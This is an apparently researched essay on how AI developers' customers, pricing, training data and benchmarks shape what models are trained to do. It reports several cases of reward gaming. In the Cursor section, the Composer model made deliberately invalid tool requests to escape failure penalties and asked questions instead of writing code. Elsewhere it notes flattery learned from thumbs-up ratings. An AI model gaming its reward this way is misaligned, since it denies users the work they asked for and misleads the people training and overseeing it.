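*M* is the density of marginal users, and the covariance is taken only among them. It is positive when the marginal users who like the feature most are also worth the most to the firm. A feature that appeals equally to profitable and unprofitable marginal users has no sorting effect, however popular it is.

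Real coders probably deserve a weight well above 0.1. Some switch models easily through OpenRouter. Programmers who have not yet chosen a developer are marginal customers too, even if existing customers never leave. Customers who pay by use can also change a developer's revenue without switching. A software company could stay with Claude for years and still double or halve its spending depending on how well the latest model works.

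### Paying by use, by subscription and through advertising

How a customer pays affects which behaviour earns the developer money. Suppose a model could answer a question in one reply or spread the answer over six, and each reply costs the developer 1 cent to produce. If a metered customer pays 3 cents a reply, the developer's immediate gain is 2 cents from one reply or 12 cents from six. If an advertiser pays 2 cents to appear beside each reply, the gain is 1 cent or 6 cents. A subscriber has already paid for the month, so the developer loses 1 cent by giving one reply or 6 cents by giving six.

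| How the developer charges | One reply | Six replies |
|---|---|---|
| By use | +2 cents | +12 cents |
| By subscription | −1 cent | −6 cents |
| Through advertising | +1 cent | +6 cents |

Charging by use may reward long answers less than it seems to, because the customer sees the bill and can compare it with the work done. A developer that solves a problem cheaply may also earn more in the end, because the customer brings it more problems. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a fixed wage. In their theory, strong incentives suit people who own the assets that careless work would damage. A freelancer's asset might be a reputation, which a developer that sells tokens also has to protect.

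A developer that sells subscriptions makes more money when customers renew. After a customer has paid for the month, each reply costs the developer money, so it has a reason to keep answers short, limit use or send easy questions to a cheaper model. But a subscriber who stops using the service will probably cancel, so the most profitable subscriber values the service enough to renew but uses it lightly. A developer could win renewals by giving good advice or by making the model pleasant enough that people would miss it, and its revenue would be much the same either way, at least for a while.

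Advertising makes users' attention valuable to a developer, and users receive no bill that would show them when a conversation has become too long. It also makes some users more valuable than others. Veiga and colleagues observe that advertisers pay more to reach wealthy newspaper readers, which gives newspapers a reason to publish content that attracts them. The developer of a chatbot funded by advertising could have a similar reason to train it to be especially good at helping people choose holidays or cars.

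The theory is less helpful on the size of these effects. Weyl, in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, extended Spence's result to businesses that serve several groups at once, such as readers and advertisers. A profit-seeking platform considers how each group benefits the marginal members of the other groups, but neglects the benefit to the other members. Tan and Wright (2018), in a comment on Weyl's article also titled *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*, pointed out that Weyl had misstated the key formulas. Properly interpreted, the formulas explain a platform's incentive to make a small change in price, which can be very different from the total gap between its actual prices and the socially best ones.

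### When the buyer is not the user

Suppose a phone company uses a model to answer customers who want to cancel their contracts. The callers want to cancel in two minutes, but the company wants the model to offer them discounts and ask whether they are sure. If the developer trains the model to do what the company wants, the model becomes more persuasive because the company pays for it, even though the callers are the ones who talk to it.

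The callers have very little influence over the developer. They did not choose the model and may not know which one they are talking to. If they dislike it, they can leave the phone company, but the developer loses money only if so many leave that the company changes its supplier. The problem is worse if the company judges the model by the share of callers who keep their contracts, because it can easily count those callers but not measure how annoyed they are.

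The same separation between buyer and user can also work in users' favour. An employee may enjoy hearing that a weak sales forecast is brilliant, while the employer who pays for the model wants someone to find the mistake. Revenue from businesses could then push developers to train models to flatter less. This depends on whether a bad answer harms the buyer. The employer loses money on a bad forecast, but much of the harm from a difficult cancellation falls on the caller.

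### Limits of the theory

Developers cannot tailor everything to the customers they most want to keep, because one model often serves many groups. Sibly (2007) analyses a monopolist that must give every type of customer the same quality, for reasons of cost or politics, and works out how much each type influences that quality. AI developers have somewhat more freedom, because they can sell several models and a business can change a model's tone through its instructions. But the underlying training is expensive, so a habit trained for one group may appear in conversations with another.

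Skills can also carry over between tasks, which would make the conflict between customers smaller than the worked example suggests. If practice at finding errors in code also made a model better at finding errors in a contract, training for coders would help lawyers too. Model B might then score +1 for chat users instead of −1, and the developer could favour its highest-paying customers without making the model worse for other customers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, too, rewarding measured work becomes more attractive when it makes the unmeasured work easier. Developers have to test each model to find out whether a particular skill carries over.

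Finally, a developer has sources of money and motivation besides its customers. A company that runs at a loss, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, also depends on investors, who may care more about revenue in five years than about this month's subscribers. Researchers may want a model that can prove theorems or help them build its successor, even if few customers ask for either. A developer may refuse a profitable request because a scandal would cost it more than the sale is worth. Any of these could lead a developer to train a model in a way that its customer mix doesn't explain.

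## How do customers' requests and ratings enter the training data?

Customers can influence a model without anyone deciding to favour them, because developers train on some of what people type. The best-documented example is OpenAI's 2022 model, InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) explains where InstructGPT's training requests came from, who judged the answers and whose preferences the model learned.

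### InstructGPT's customers and labellers

OpenAI took most of the requests from its Playground, a web page where customers could try out its models. It told them in a recurring notice that it might train on what they typed. It left out requests from customers' finished products and kept at most 200 requests per user, so a customer who sent thousands contributed no more requests than one who sent 200, regardless of what either paid.

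Contractors sorted the requests by purpose. Generating new text, which would include a marketer's request for a water bottle description, made up 45.6% of them. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4% and rewriting 6.6%. The rest were mostly summaries, classification and questions about a supplied text. Very little of the training data was code.

This mix affected what the model was good at. For comparison, the team trained GPT-3, the model underlying InstructGPT, on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. These collections favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. On customers' requests, labellers preferred a version of InstructGPT that had only imitated human-written answers to the T0 model about 73% of the time, and to the FLAN model about 70%. The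 test requests came from the same source as the training requests, so the result shows that this version suited OpenAI's customers better. The models might have ranked differently on other people's requests.

Customers supplied the requests, but about 40 contractors judged the answers, ranking four to nine at a time. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged a given comparison. They could not see where an answer would appear, so a contractor choosing between a plain and a vivid description of a bottle had to guess what the marketer needed.

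OpenAI's researchers also influenced the judgments by writing the labellers' instructions. For example, they told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. The researchers suspected this was partly why the model hedged on easy questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they had trained the model to match the preferences of their labellers, themselves and, indirectly, OpenAI's customers. They did not think these customers represented everyone who might use or be affected by a model. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The researchers warned that a customer might want a model that maximised the time people spent on its platform, which those people might not want.

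Developers still buy human comparisons, but they now also use large numbers of model-written examples and tasks with automatic checks. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. A developer can order such problems from a supplier without seeing any customer's request. Customers' conversations remain a possible source of training data, and each developer's terms determine which ones it may use.

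### Whose conversations can developers use?

The main division is between personal accounts and business accounts. The table gives the default rules for four developers.

| Developer | Personal accounts | Business accounts and API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on chats unless the user opts out | Does not train on them unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | May train on chats and coding sessions unless the user turns this off | Does not train on them unless the organisation opts in |
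| Google | May train on Gemini chats while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Does not train on paid API use, but may train on unpaid use |
| xAI | May train on Grok chats unless the user opts out | Separate enterprise terms apply |

OpenAI sets out its rules in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. Anthropic used to be stricter about personal accounts. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) described Anthropic's approach as "opt-in", with no training on customers' data by default. In August 2025, Anthropic said it would ask users of its free, Pro and Max plans whether to allow training on their data. Existing users had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude.

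Anthropic may now train on a person's chats unless they disable the setting. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate, but the default matters because many people never change it. Anthropic also now keeps data for five years instead of 30 days if users allow training. The new terms cover Claude Code on personal plans, and Anthropic told users that their data would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning.

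Google's rules for developers depend on whether they pay. Under the 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google could use code that a programmer sent on the free allowance to improve its products, but not code sent from a paid account. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the paid terms also covered free use. For consumers, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* states that human reviewers read some chats, assess the answers and suggest better ones.

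xAI can draw on a social network as well as a chatbot. In July 2024, X added users' posts to the material it might use to train Grok, according to MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024). BAA Atlas' *Does Grok train on your data?*, a third-party guide, lists an opt-out for both posts and chats. Meta trains on people's exchanges with its AI assistant and on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Nearly all its revenue comes from advertisers, so the people whose words it uses are mostly different from the businesses that pay it.

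### Do the data and the money come from different people?

According to Anthropic's accounts, metered use brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and most of that use probably falls under the commercial terms that exclude training. Subscriptions brought in the other 21%, but some of these were office seats, which Anthropic also excludes from training. So the customers whose conversations Anthropic can train on by default probably supply, in total, at most about a fifth of its revenue.

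Paying customers and the people whose chats can be used for training overlap more at OpenAI, because consumers supply about half of its revenue and it may train on their chats. But roughly eleven in twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing, so most of the people whose chats OpenAI may train on bring in no subscription revenue.

Data from the work that large organisations do on their own accounts and systems is therefore mostly missing, and a developer that relied on conversations alone would learn much more about consumers than about banks. Data about professions is less scarce. A self-employed programmer on Anthropic's $200-a-month plan pays far more than most subscribers, and Anthropic may train on their Claude Code sessions. People also use personal accounts for paid work, which made up 27% of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues sampled in June 2025.

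Some businesses do share their data. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* invites organisations to contribute Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic may keep for up to two years. OpenAI offers some API customers up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models, or 10 million on smaller ones, for traffic they share, according to *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, a million tokens a day would be worth $4 to $20, or at most about $7,300 a year. OpenAI's prices differ, but an offer of about that size would appeal much more to a small start-up than to a company with a million-dollar bill. OpenAI's Enterprise customers cannot share this traffic.

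Feedback buttons are another exception. If an employee with a business account clicks thumbs-down on a Claude answer, Anthropic may train on the material they report, even though it excludes the employee's other chats. The training data could therefore include a large client's complaints but not its ordinary work.

A developer with permission to use conversations can train on them in different ways. If it uses only the requests, and experts or automatic checks grade the model's answers, consumers influence what the model practises but not what counts as a good answer. InstructGPT was trained this way. If the developer also rewards answers that users rate highly, consumers influence both. In 2025, thumbs-up ratings used this way contributed to a flattering version of GPT-4o.

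### Training for businesses without their data

When OpenAI did not yet have enough suitable requests to train InstructGPT, it asked labellers to invent some based on the uses people had described when applying for access. This was an early way of training a model to serve customers without using their conversations. Developers now do something similar with training environments, but spend far more on it.

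If many companies want a model that can update customer records in Salesforce, a widely used sales program, the developer can pay a supplier to build an imitation of it. The supplier fills the imitation with invented customers and writes tasks, each with a grader that checks the final records. The model can then practise without seeing any real company's data. Other environments that Barber and Denain describe imitate Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, which financial analysts use. Coding environments have also become more like real jobs, with a code repository, a project tracker and an editor.

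Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Suppliers usually charge $200 to $2,000 per task, so $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it went toward building the environments themselves. Anthropic has not published what it spent. For comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 is about $19 billion.

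Contracts with suppliers often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive purchase. Rivals that buy the same non-exclusive tasks may develop models with similar skills even if their customers differ.

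Developers also buy work from professionals. *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, a catalogue from the supplier Surge AI, lists expert-written questions about company filings, invoices and medical records, along with charts from healthcare, finance and manufacturing. Some developers can train on a full dataset first and pay only if it improves the metrics they care about. Surge then earns money when those metrics improve, even if an accountant using the model would notice no improvement.

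Businesses can help more directly as partners. Barber and Denain cite Anthropic's work with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's work on shopping with Shopify and the payments company Stripe. They think such partners probably help create environments or tasks, but don't know the details. A partner can explain which mistakes matter in its software without handing over its customers' records.

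Customers' requests can also influence training through usage summaries. Anthropic's Economic Index has sorted API requests by occupational task, which shows that a developer can study what businesses do without training on their text. Google's 2024 terms for paid API use also let it collect token counts, software errors and quality metrics to run the service. If a developer saw that insurers' requests often failed, it could order more insurance tasks for training. OpenAI confirms that it does part of this with data from organisations that opt in, using the data to identify usage patterns and to inform later evaluation and training.

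A developer might put little training into something many customers ask for, either because the model can already do it or because it can't yet do it at all. A model learns from a task by comparing better and worse attempts, so it learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached around 70%.

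### Cursor's training on programmers' behaviour

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its models directly on what its customers do. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company first used this method on Tab, a feature that suggests edits as a programmer types. The programmer can accept or reject each suggestion, which gives a simple reward signal.

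The size of the penalty for a rejection affects how often such a model makes suggestions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accepted suggestion earns 1 point and a rejected one loses half a point. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, a suggestion is worth making when

$$p - 0.5(1-p) > 0$$

This is true when *p* is above one third. With no penalty, the model would gain by making any suggestion that had some chance of success, however annoying the failed ones were.

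Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is harder to score because it may edit many files over a long session. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started from Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model, and trained it further on code. It then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks that matched the most common uses of its product. Such a simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite closely, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real use, in a cycle of about five hours:

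1. Cursor releases a version of the model and collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with it.
2. It converts their responses into rewards, for example by tracking what happens to the model's edits.
3. It adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It runs the new version through its tests and releases it if there is no significant decline.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the method increased the measure of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates or the number of users. If the 2.28% is a relative change and 60 in 100 edits stayed before, about 61 would stay afterwards. That is a small gain from one test, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

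Composer, Cursor's model, also learned to raise its reward without helping users. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failure. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

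The other case was subtler, because users sometimes want Composer to clarify an ambiguous request before editing code. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question and writing no code. It began to put off risky edits this way, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Cursor also builds its own judgment of what customers want into the reward. For Composer 2, it subtracts a penalty for effort:

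$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here *x* combines the amount of text, the number of tool requests and the number of turns, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With the illustrative values *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort subtract 2 points, but going from 99 units to 102 subtracts only about 0.3. Training therefore pushes the model strongly to finish easy tasks quickly, but still lets it work for a long time on hard ones. Cursor reasons that people notice a small delay more when the task is simple.

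Whether programmers keep an edit is probably a better sign that it helped than whether a user liked an answer, because programmers usually remove code that doesn't work. But bad code can survive if nobody checks it. A general chatbot has no equally good record of what happened after someone took its advice. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which would let one customer's habits shape the model that customer uses.

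### The missing proportions

Recent laws require developers to disclose some of their sources, but not in enough detail to show how much each source contributes. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to document their training data under 12 headings. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names specific datasets in its response, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). PYMNTS reported that both list general categories, including public information, partners' data, data from users who have not opted out, human-generated data and synthetic data.

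The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the European Union's template for training-data summaries has developers state whether they trained on users' interactions and which services those came from. Maynard, who compiled the completed summaries, found that they give data sizes only in broad ranges. Many summaries are also missing or hard to find. By August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had needed to search extensively by hand to find those it assessed in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

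Developers voluntarily disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about, and that their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI no points for disclosure of how it acquires data or which usage data it trains on.

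Two developers could describe their data sources in the same general categories even if one took 2% of its post-training data from consumer chats and the other took 40%. Even exact percentages would be hard to interpret, because a small amount of data can produce a lot of training. A model might attempt a 50-word task 64 times and write thousands of tokens each time, so a purchased task could affect the model far more than a stored chat of the same length.

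## How do customers influence the tests that models are built to pass?

Developers rarely publish their training mixes, but they publish test scores with every major model. Some of those tests will have guided training for months beforehand. If a developer adopts a customer's test, the customer can therefore influence a model without contributing any training data.

Suppose a developer adopts a set of 220 accounting tasks as an evaluation target, and its current model passes half of them. Staff read the failed attempts, notice that the model often mislabels columns, and order more practice tasks with spreadsheets. They train several candidate models on different amounts of the new data and choose the one that scores best, provided its scores on other tests have not dropped too much. At launch, the developer publishes the score next to its rivals' scores, which gives the rivals a reason to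 adopt the same test.

The size of a test limits which decisions it can guide. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, chance alone typically moves the score by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On a test with 220 tasks and a 50% pass rate, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so a one-point change would be hard to detect. With 2,000 tasks, it falls to 1.1 points. Large tests with automatic grading can guide small everyday decisions, while a test that needs an accountant to read every answer is better suited to comparing nearly finished models.

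### Customers who write tests

Some tests now come from companies that buy models. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, created FrontierCode. OpenAI reported FrontierCode results for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI also reported results on a test of legal assignments named after Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes results for Claude Opus 5 on tests from Cursor and from Zapier, which connects business applications.

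These companies know which mistakes cost them money. A coding agent that fixes a fault but leaves behind six unnecessary files creates work for whoever reviews the change, and a test that only checks whether the code runs would miss the extra files. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, it told the model to avoid excessive test files and follow the project's conventions, because the goal was "clean, mergeable code".

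Some customers also have private tests. In OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, an executive at the trading firm Jane Street reports the model's results on the firm's own coding benchmarks and on "trading intuition evaluations". Such testimonials are poor evidence of quality because OpenAI chose which ones to print, but they do show that some customers test models before or around the launch, when complaints may still lead to changes. A freelance marketer with a $20 subscription has no comparable way to report that the new model writes worse product descriptions.

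### What launch tables include

The table below counts the tests in launch material for one 2024 model and one more recent model from each of three developers. Each row in a developer's results table counts as one test, classified by the task the model has to do rather than by the developer's heading. Office work includes operating a computer and researching on the web. A mixed exam counts as science and mathematics only if most of its questions come from those subjects.

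| Kind of test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Office work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Science and mathematics | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Chat preference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
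| Writing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 13 | 14 | 40 | 20 |

The count for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o leaves out separate results for images and sound. The Fable figures come from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Gemini 3 Pro is a generation behind Google's current Gemini 4, and GPT-6 Astra has had one update since its launch. "Other" includes puzzles, general knowledge, robotics and finding facts in long documents.

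Office work grew the most, from none of the 27 tests in 2024 to 16 of the 74 more recent ones. Coding's share fell slightly, from 5 of 27 (19%) to 11 of 74 (15%), but the coding tests became much more like paid work. In 2024 all three developers relied on short, self-contained problems, such as writing a single function, whereas the newer tests involve changes to whole projects.

None of the six tables includes a test devoted to writing, although writing made up about 24% of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues sampled. Some office tests grade reports and other documents, so developers pay some attention to prose, but a copywriter or novelist would learn little from these tables. The zeros for chat preference are slightly misleading because Google reported Gemini 3's rating from public voting in the text of its announcement, not in the table.

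The table also leaves out most safety testing, which developers report elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a separate safety document, covers biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, and the model's ability to improve AI systems.

Readers cannot tell from a launch post how much each test mattered in training. A developer may have used one test every day for months and run another once, the week before launch. The developer can also leave out tests on which its model did badly. OpenAI labels eight of the 40 rows in its GPT-6 Astra table as internal, including database migration and design tasks, but there is no way to tell how many other internal tests it has. One of those can matter more than everything in the table. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI called off the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in internal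 tests of whether it stayed within the scope of its instructions.

In a rare statement of a training aim, OpenAI said it trained the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, to follow professional conventions in fields such as law, sales, finance and accounting when making slides, spreadsheets and documents. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in outside testing, the new Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a broad index but no higher on an index of coding agents, where Sol lost three points. This suggests that OpenAI wants more office customers as well as more programmers, though one release does not establish a trend.

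OpenAI now advertises cost alongside quality. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's 2024 tables had no cost figures. The cost of each task matters a great deal to a company paying for millions of them, while a subscriber notices it only through usage limits.

### Tests built from paid work

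OpenAI designed GDPval to measure work that people are paid to do (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of work on a computer. The list therefore reflects the labour market rather than OpenAI's sales. It includes software developers, lawyers, sales managers and film editors, but no marketing managers or copywriters.

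Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and OpenAI released 220 of them. Another professional in the same occupation compares two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human expert, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. The judges agreed with one another about 71% of the time.

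The judge is a fellow professional, not the client who would pay for the work. When the test came out in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% that December, and GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026.

SWE-Lancer puts a price on each task. Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI built it in 2025 from 1,488 freelance jobs that had paid a total of $1 million, ranging from $50 for a small repair to $32,000 for a new feature. In some tasks the model writes code, and automatic tests operate the finished program as a user would. In others the model chooses between freelancers' proposals, and the grader checks whether its choice matches the original hiring manager's.

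Scoring a model by dollars earned instead of tasks completed changes which improvements raise its score most. If a test has nine repairs worth $100 each and one feature worth $9,100, a model that completes only the repairs solves 90% of the tasks but earns 9% of the money. A team trying to raise the dollar score would work on the feature, even though most of the clients wanted repairs. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.2% of the code-writing tasks in the public portion.

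The best-known test for customer service is tau-bench. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, released it in 2024. One language model plays a customer of an airline or online shop, and the model being tested responds to it. The tested model is given the company's rules and access to its booking or order records. A program then compares the final records with the correct ones and checks whether the model gave the customer any required information.

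This scoring suits the company that buys the agent. If the rules forbid a refund, a model that refuses politely and one that refuses rudely can get the same score, and so can a model that leaves the customer baffled. Sierra also measures consistency, because a company cannot rely on an agent that follows its rules only most of the time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of succeeding *k* times in a row is

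$$p^k$$

A model with a 90% success rate would complete the same task eight times in a row only 43% of the time. In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks and succeeded eight times in a row on fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks.

### Why developers drop tests

None of these three tests appears in the results tables for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, largely because models were already scoring high on them. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had solved 98.7% of the telephone-company tasks in a later version of tau-bench, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher.

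SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues published in 2023, contains 2,294 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model edits the code, and the grader runs the project's tests. OpenAI had software developers check the tasks and in August 2024 released a set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard coding score in announcements of new models.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Its staff had audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found serious faults in 59% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce details of some original solutions from memory. A developer that kept trying to raise its score would increasingly have been training its models to satisfy faulty tests or benefiting from leaked answers, and neither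 would have helped programmers much.

The replacements leave more room for improvement. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0. On AutomationBench, Zapier's test of business workflows, Anthropic reports 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video, judges accepted 41.3% of Fable 5.2's projects as at least as good as the paid freelancer's work. The best system scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025.

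### Tests compared with the labour market

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the whole range of public tests. It compares 43 tests of AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 American occupations. GPT-5 matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to occupations and skills in a US government database. People checked 90 of the matches, with about 90% agreement.

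Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, dominated the tests, although only 7.6% of American jobs are in those fields. The table shows three other fields that the tests largely missed, even though most of the work in them happens on a computer.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

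GDPval reached 11 of the 23 broad job families in the database, SWE-Lancer reached two, and all 43 tests together reached 13. The tests concentrated on finding information and working with computers, and rarely tested dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience explains the pattern better than economic value does, because test builders favour tasks that are easy to describe and check. Their data fit that explanation but do not rule out others. They compared tests with wages and employment, but AI developers' sales across occupations are not proportional to wages. Coding tools took 55% of departmental AI spending in 2025, by Menlo's estimate, so a concentration on programming looks much less odd when tests are compared with what businesses spend on AI.

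The study also covers mostly academic tests, and many of them may not guide any developer's training. This can change quickly, and OpenAI, for example, now promotes its results on legal assignments. If developers' private tests resemble those in the results tables published with the newest models, they probably cover office work better than the study's 43 tests do.

### Votes from people who don't pay

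Visitors to LMArena, a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, influence models by voting. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating *R* for each model, using a formula much like the one for a reward model:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

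VentureBeat reported that Google's Gemini 3 scored 50 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and 280 points higher for web development. Excluding ties, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes, and a 280-point lead means winning about 83%.

LMArena's voters use the models for free, and each vote counts equally whether the voter's employer spends $10 million a year on AI or nothing. The results are therefore closer to a survey of chat users than to one weighted by spending. LMArena has a separate ranking for creative writing, which the launch tables lack. But voters judge the text in front of them, so a vivid description of a water bottle can win even if it exaggerates. Voters also tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers, so LMArena now adjusts its main ratings for length and formatting.

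*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) accused LMArena of giving a few large developers an unfair advantage. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and described a policy that let developers withdraw scores they did not like. It estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena.

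Private testing can raise a score by luck alone. If 27 equally good versions each have a rating with a typical error of 5 points, the highest-rated one will appear about 10 points better than it is. A 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of the time, but it could change the order of closely matched models. More votes after the release would reduce the error.

Access to the data could matter more. In an experiment for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, adding LMArena data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. ArenaHard is a set of requests taken from the site and scored by an AI judge, so human voters might not have noticed as large a difference. Even so, the experiment shows that a developer can train effectively for this audience.

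LMArena replied that private testing was open to all developers, that it published a score only for the version a developer released, and that choosing the version people prefer is a reasonable way to improve a model. Both sides agree that developers use the votes to choose between versions of a model. In April 2025, for example, Meta publicised second place for an experimental Llama 4 model tuned for conversation, but the downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. LMArena then changed its rules to require clearer labelling and reproducible results.

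LMArena has since become a company. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, so some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers. The tables for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 don't include a rating from the site. Their developers could still use people's votes to choose between unreleased versions, and readers couldn't tell from a launch post.

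## Has coding revenue steered training toward code?

The benchmark results that companies publish when they launch frontier models include several coding tests and none devoted to writing, which fits the idea that companies train for the customers who spend the most. But OpenAI and Anthropic both built coding models before programmers paid them much, so coding revenue cannot explain why they started, although the hope of future revenue might.

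### Coding models and coding revenue since 2021

Most of the dates below come from the two companies' announcements. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) gives Anthropic's 2023 revenue from the company's prospectus, and the investment blog Inter Capital reports Claude Code's run rate for November 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's change of priorities in March 2026.

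| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Founded, with no product yet | Releases Codex, a model trained on public code, which powers GitHub's Copilot assistant |
| 2023 | First Claude models; revenue of $41 million for the year | Withdraws Codex in March and leaves coding to its general models |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves 64% of an internal coding test, up from 38% for Claude 3 Opus | |
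| September 2024 | | Previews o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Claude Code | GPT-4.5, promoted partly for its writing |
| May 2025 | General release of Claude Code | Preview of a coding agent, also named Codex |
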